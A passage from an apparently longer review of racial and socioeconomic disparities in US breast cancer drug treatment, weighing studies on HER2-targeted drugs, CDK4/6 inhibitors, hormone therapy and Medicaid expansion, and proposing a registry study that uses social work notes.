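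Region may explain part of the change. In 2010–11, patients in the South were about half as likely to get a HER2-targeted drug as patients in the Northeast (ratio 0.47), but by 2016–17 the two regions were nearly equal (0.96). Almost half of the Black patients lived in the South, compared with a third of the White patients. If Black women were less likely to get the drugs because Southern clinics were slow to adopt them, an analysis that adjusts for region will exclude that part of the racial gap.

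Adjusting for whether patients received a low-income Medicare subsidy did not change the findings much. But the claims don't show why a patient went without the drug, and the measure of other illnesses may miss risk factors for heart disease, which can be a good reason to avoid trastuzumab. Equal treatment rates can also still be too low, since more than a third of patients went untreated in 2018–19.

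*Clinical, Sociodemographic, and Facility-Related Factors Influencing HER2-Targeted Therapy* reports that use of HER2-targeted drugs for metastatic breast cancer rose between 2013 and 2020, but differences in use by social background and type of hospital persisted.

### CDK4/6 inhibitors and pertuzumab

Doctors add CDK4/6 inhibitors, which are tablets such as palbociclib, to hormone therapy for advanced hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative cancers. In *Racial disparities and utilization trends of first-line targeted therapies*, Martei, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 5,173 women with such cancers at about 280 US cancer clinics. They checked which women started one of the drugs within 90 days of a metastatic diagnosis.

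In 2019, 54% of White patients and 44% of Black patients started a drug. Based on the published counts, the 95% range for this gap is roughly 2 to 20 percentage points. In 2021 the gap reversed: 54% of White patients and 74% of Black patients started a drug. However, the 2021 data stop before the end of the year and include only about 70 Black patients. The trends still differed significantly by race after adjustment.

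Martei and colleagues had expected a larger disparity for tablets than for infusions, because American patients often have to pay their share of a tablet's price when they collect it from the pharmacy, whereas clinics usually bill them for an infusion afterwards. They therefore also examined pertuzumab, an infused drug, in 2,321 women with HER2-positive metastatic cancer, and found no significant racial difference in the trends.

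This is weak support for the cost explanation. In 2020, 49% of White patients and 32% of Black patients started pertuzumab, a wider gap than for tablets in 2019. The study had only 37 Black patients that year, so the true gap could have been anywhere from about zero to 34 percentage points. It was too small to show that both groups receive infused drugs at equal rates.

Patients who did not start a CDK4/6 inhibitor within 90 days were not necessarily undertreated. Martei and colleagues cite a Dutch trial in which patients did about equally well whether they took the drug as part of their first treatment or their second. Some doctors may have held the drug back for that reason. The clinic records also lacked information on patients' other illnesses and on whether the cancer was threatening vital organs.

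Goyal, Candrilli and colleagues (2024), in *Social Determinants of Health and Other Predictors in Initiation of Treatment*, found a difference by county income but no clear difference by race. They studied 752 Medicare patients whose cancer was already metastatic at diagnosis, between 2015 and 2017. Women in the highest-income quarter of counties started CDK4/6 inhibitors at 1.70 times the rate of women in the lowest (95% range 1.03 to 2.81). The adjusted ratio for race was 0.96, but with a range of 0.69 to 1.33, a substantial gap in either direction is possible. The analysis also adjusted for county income, so it would not show a racial gap that arose through income.

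### Hormone-blocking drugs

Studies of hormone therapy are the most relevant to UCSF, because Sun and colleagues probably labelled many patients as treated on the basis of these drugs.

HoSang, Bleicher and colleagues (2025), in *Low Socioeconomic Status at the Patient and Institutional Level*, used a national hospital database that covers about 70% of US cancer cases. They identified 680,843 women who should have been considered for hormone therapy because their tumour was receptor-positive and either larger than a centimetre or at stage II or III. They classed a woman as having low socioeconomic status if she was uninsured, was on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), or lived in an area in the lowest quarter for income or education. They classed the tenth of hospitals with the most such patients as low-status.

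| Odds of starting hormone therapy within a year | Before adjustment | After adjustment (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-status patients compared with others | 0.65 | 0.79 (0.71–0.88) |
| Low-status hospitals compared with others | 0.62 | 0.79 (0.68–0.92) |
| Black patients compared with White | 0.52 | 0.60 (0.53–0.68) |

Adjusting for tumour characteristics, other illnesses and other factors shrank all three gaps but did not remove them. However, the odds ratios don't match the treatment rates HoSang and colleagues report. Both types of hospital started 75% of patients on time, which would give an unadjusted odds ratio of 1, not 0.62. The widest gap between patients was at low-status hospitals, where 78% of higher-status patients and 74% of low-status patients started on time, an odds ratio of 0.80. The regressions excluded patients with missing data, so they may describe a smaller and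 rather different group. Poorer patients seem to have been treated less often, but the size of the gap is uncertain and the difference between hospitals is doubtful.

Racial gaps may be smaller where everyone has the same insurer. *Self-reported racial and ethnic discrimination in patient-provider interactions* (Bitsie, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,610 women with receptor-positive tumours who belonged to Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which both insures and treats its members. Among White women, 11.5% did not start hormone therapy, compared with 10.6% of women from racial and ethnic minorities.

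In the same data, the share of women who did not start still differed by income, at 17% of those with household incomes below $25,000 and 9% of those with at least $90,000. These rates are not adjusted for age, and the women who did not start were older on average, so clinical need may explain part of the difference.

Bitsie and colleagues also had survey answers, which registries lack. The survey asked women how often doctors had paid less attention to them, or discriminated against them, because of their race or ethnicity. Of those who reported any such experience, 14.3% did not start hormone therapy, compared with 10.7% of the others. After adjustment for age, stage, income and other factors, their odds of not starting were 1.43 times those of the others (95% range 1.05 to 1.93). Some women may have answered after deciding against the drug, and that decision could have changed how they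 saw the doctor. However, the result was similar when the researchers used only the first interview, which took place on average two months after diagnosis.

If Black women get less hormone therapy, their preferences probably don't explain it. *Declination of Treatment, Racial and Ethnic Disparity, and Overall Survival* (Freeman, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that among 2.8 million US patients, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients were less likely than White patients to decline hormone therapy. Black and Asian patients were more likely to decline chemotherapy, radiotherapy or surgery. Doctors usually combine trastuzumab, a HER2-targeted drug, with chemotherapy, so chemotherapy refusals could explain part of a gap in HER2-targeted treatment. However, patients can only decline treatment they are offered, so low refusal rates do not show that doctors offered it to every woman.

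Unlike the results above, *Racial disparities in breast cancer treatment patterns and treatment related adverse events* reports a higher prescription rate for Black women than for White women. In its records of 17,454 patients from a single hospital system, 12% of Black women and 7.7% of White women had a prescription for an aromatase inhibitor. Black women also had higher recorded rates of surgery (58% against 50%) and radiotherapy (42% against 28%). But most breast cancer patients have surgery, so many of these women must have had some treatment elsewhere. If White women did so more often, the system's records would understate their treatment more.

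### Which adjustments remove part of the disparity

The studies agree fairly well on what counts as clinical need, but most also adjust for something that could be part of a disparity.

| Study | Clinical need | Possibly part of the disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Age, stage, hormone receptors, other illnesses | Region |
| Martei and colleagues | Age, general fitness | Insurance, type of practice, share of Black patients at the practice, state Medicaid policy |
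| Goyal and colleagues | Age, other illnesses, tumour size and grade, where the cancer had spread | Low-income subsidy, county income and education, rural or urban home |
| HoSang and colleagues | Age, other illnesses, stage, grade, HER2 status | Type of hospital and, in the comparison by race, socioeconomic status |
| Bitsie and colleagues | Age, stage | Income, education, country of birth |

Martei and colleagues' list of adjustment variables is the hardest to interpret. In their CDK4/6 group, the typical Black patient went to a practice where 19% of patients were Black, compared with 9% for the typical White patient. Practices with more Black patients used the drugs slightly less. If those practices have less money or fewer staff, adjusting for practice hides part of the difference in treatment that Black women experience.

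Pittell, Calip and colleagues (2024), in *Racialized economic segregation and inequities in treatment initiation and survival*, used the same clinic database to compare 27,459 women with metastatic breast cancer by neighbourhood. They deliberately did not adjust for insurance because they considered it part of the disparity. Women in the least privileged areas waited a median of 38 days for their first drug treatment, compared with 31 days in the most privileged areas. Their adjusted rate of starting treatment was about 10% lower (the abstract gives a ratio of 0.87 and the results section 0.905). These figures cover any cancer drug, so they do not show whether the women got the right one.

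Better information about need can also make a gap disappear. *Racial disparities in initiation of chemotherapy among breast cancer patients* examined 11,993 women in Georgia for whom chemotherapy was optional. Black women had 1.41 times the odds of starting it (95% range 1.28 to 1.56), which may mean some had a harsh treatment they did not need. The gap was not significant among women who'd had a genetic tumour test that helps predict whether chemotherapy is worthwhile (odds ratio 0.90, range 0.71 to 1.14).

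The comparison can't show that testing removed the gap. The test may have reduced doctors' guesswork, but the women who got it may also have differed from the rest in their tumours, doctors or insurance.

### Medicaid expansion as a natural experiment

Insured and uninsured women differ in many other ways, so studying a change in the law can be a better way to measure the effect of insurance than comparing the two groups directly. From 2014, the Affordable Care Act offered US states funding to extend Medicaid to more low-income adults, but some states refused.

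*Medicaid expansion is associated with treatment receipt, timeliness, and outcomes* (2023) uses this split to study young women with breast cancer. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in expansion states with the change elsewhere. For 33,166 women with receptor-positive cancer at stages I to III, the shares who received hormone therapy were:

| | Before expansion | After expansion | Change |
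|---|---|---|---|
| States that expanded Medicaid | 85.21% | 86.46% | +1.25 |
| States that did not | 84.32% | 82.79% | −1.53 |

The changes differ by 2.78 percentage points, or 2.42 after adjustment (95% range 0.56 to 4.28). This difference averages over all the young women in the expansion states, most of whom would have had the same insurance anyway. If one woman in ten gained coverage and the policy affected nobody else, the treatment rate among those who gained it would have risen by about 24 points.

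More than half of the unadjusted effect comes from the fall in the states that did not expand. The estimate is right only if treatment would have fallen by the same amount in the expansion states without the policy, which nobody can observe directly. The study also found no significant change in other treatments at stages I to III, or in any treatment at stage IV.

A later study of more than 1.5 million women, *Medicaid Expansion and Overall Mortality Among Women With Breast Cancer* (2026), associates expansion with lower mortality. The reduction was small for Black women, and their five-year result was not significant. Women in higher-income neighbourhoods had some of the largest reductions, although Medicaid is for people on low incomes. Something else may have improved in the same states at the same time.

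Martei and colleagues found that women in expansion states were less likely to get CDK4/6 inhibitors. They compared different states rather than the same states before and after expansion, so long-standing differences between states could explain the result. The difference-in-differences result is better evidence that insurance affects who gets hormone therapy, though it supports a claim about the health system rather than about individual oncologists.

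### What a real disparity adds to an AUROC

The Medicare study of HER2-targeted drugs reports the groups, the drugs, the years and the size of the gap, none of which a prediction score shows. The gap would also hardly affect the score, as in the invented clinic example about unstable housing. Among patients diagnosed in 2010–11, Black and Hispanic women made up about 16.7% of the untreated patients and 12.6% of the treated ones. A model given only whether a patient belonged to either group would have an AUROC of 0.52.

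A text model that could estimate patients' ages would predict treatment better than one that detected the racial disparity perfectly. After adjustment, patients aged 80 or over were 0.46 times as likely to get a HER2-targeted drug as those under 70. If everyone under 80 had the same treatment rate, the oldest patients would make up about 40% of the untreated group and 14% of the treated group, and age alone would give an AUROC of about 0.63. Frailty and heart disease justify some of the difference in treatment, though doctors may also be undertreating healthy women in their eighties.

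Disparities can also change over a period as long as the UCSF study's (2012 to 2021). Nationally, the gap in HER2-targeted treatment for Hispanic patients closed during roughly those years, and the gap in CDK4/6 inhibitor treatment for Black patients appears to have reversed. A single score for the whole period would average over these changes.

### Joining registry data with social work notes

Bitsie and colleagues could not account for transport even with detailed surveys, and Goyal and colleagues mostly had to use the average income of a patient's county. Social work notes would therefore be most useful as a source of specific circumstances, such as having no car or looking after a sick husband, to add to a registry study:

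1. Choose one drug and the women who should get it, such as hormone therapy for receptor-positive cancer at stages I to III. Take stage and receptor status from the registry, and use claims to find prescriptions from other hospitals.
2. Use only notes written before the first oncology appointment. As in the liver transplant study, have a language model answer set questions about them, such as whether the patient has a reliable way to get to the clinic, and check its answers against human readers.
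3. Survey a random sample of all eligible women, including those without notes. A note that doesn't mention transport may only mean that nobody asked.
4. Record separately whether the oncologist offered the drug, whether the patient accepted, and whether she collected it. A gap in offers would point to the clinic, while a gap in collection might point to cost or travel.
5. Compare women with and without each circumstance who have the same clinical need, first without adjusting for insurance and hospital, then with both.

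Such a study would need many patients. Suppose 10% of eligible women have transport problems, and 75% of them start hormone therapy, compared with 80% of the others. Researchers would need about 6,400 eligible women to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap. The UCSF cohort probably included about 2,000 women with receptor-positive tumours, so several hospitals would have to take part.

Mistakes in reading the notes would further increase the number of women needed. If the language model identified 80% of the women with transport problems and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, more than a third of the flagged women would not have transport problems. The apparent gap would shrink from 5 points to about 3, and the study would need about 13,000 women.

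If women with transport problems started the drug less often, that wouldn't prove transport was the cause, since they may also be frailer or poorer. Hospitals could test this by offering free rides to a random half of them. If more of the women offered rides started the drug, that would show that transport had been keeping some patients from treatment and that rides could help.
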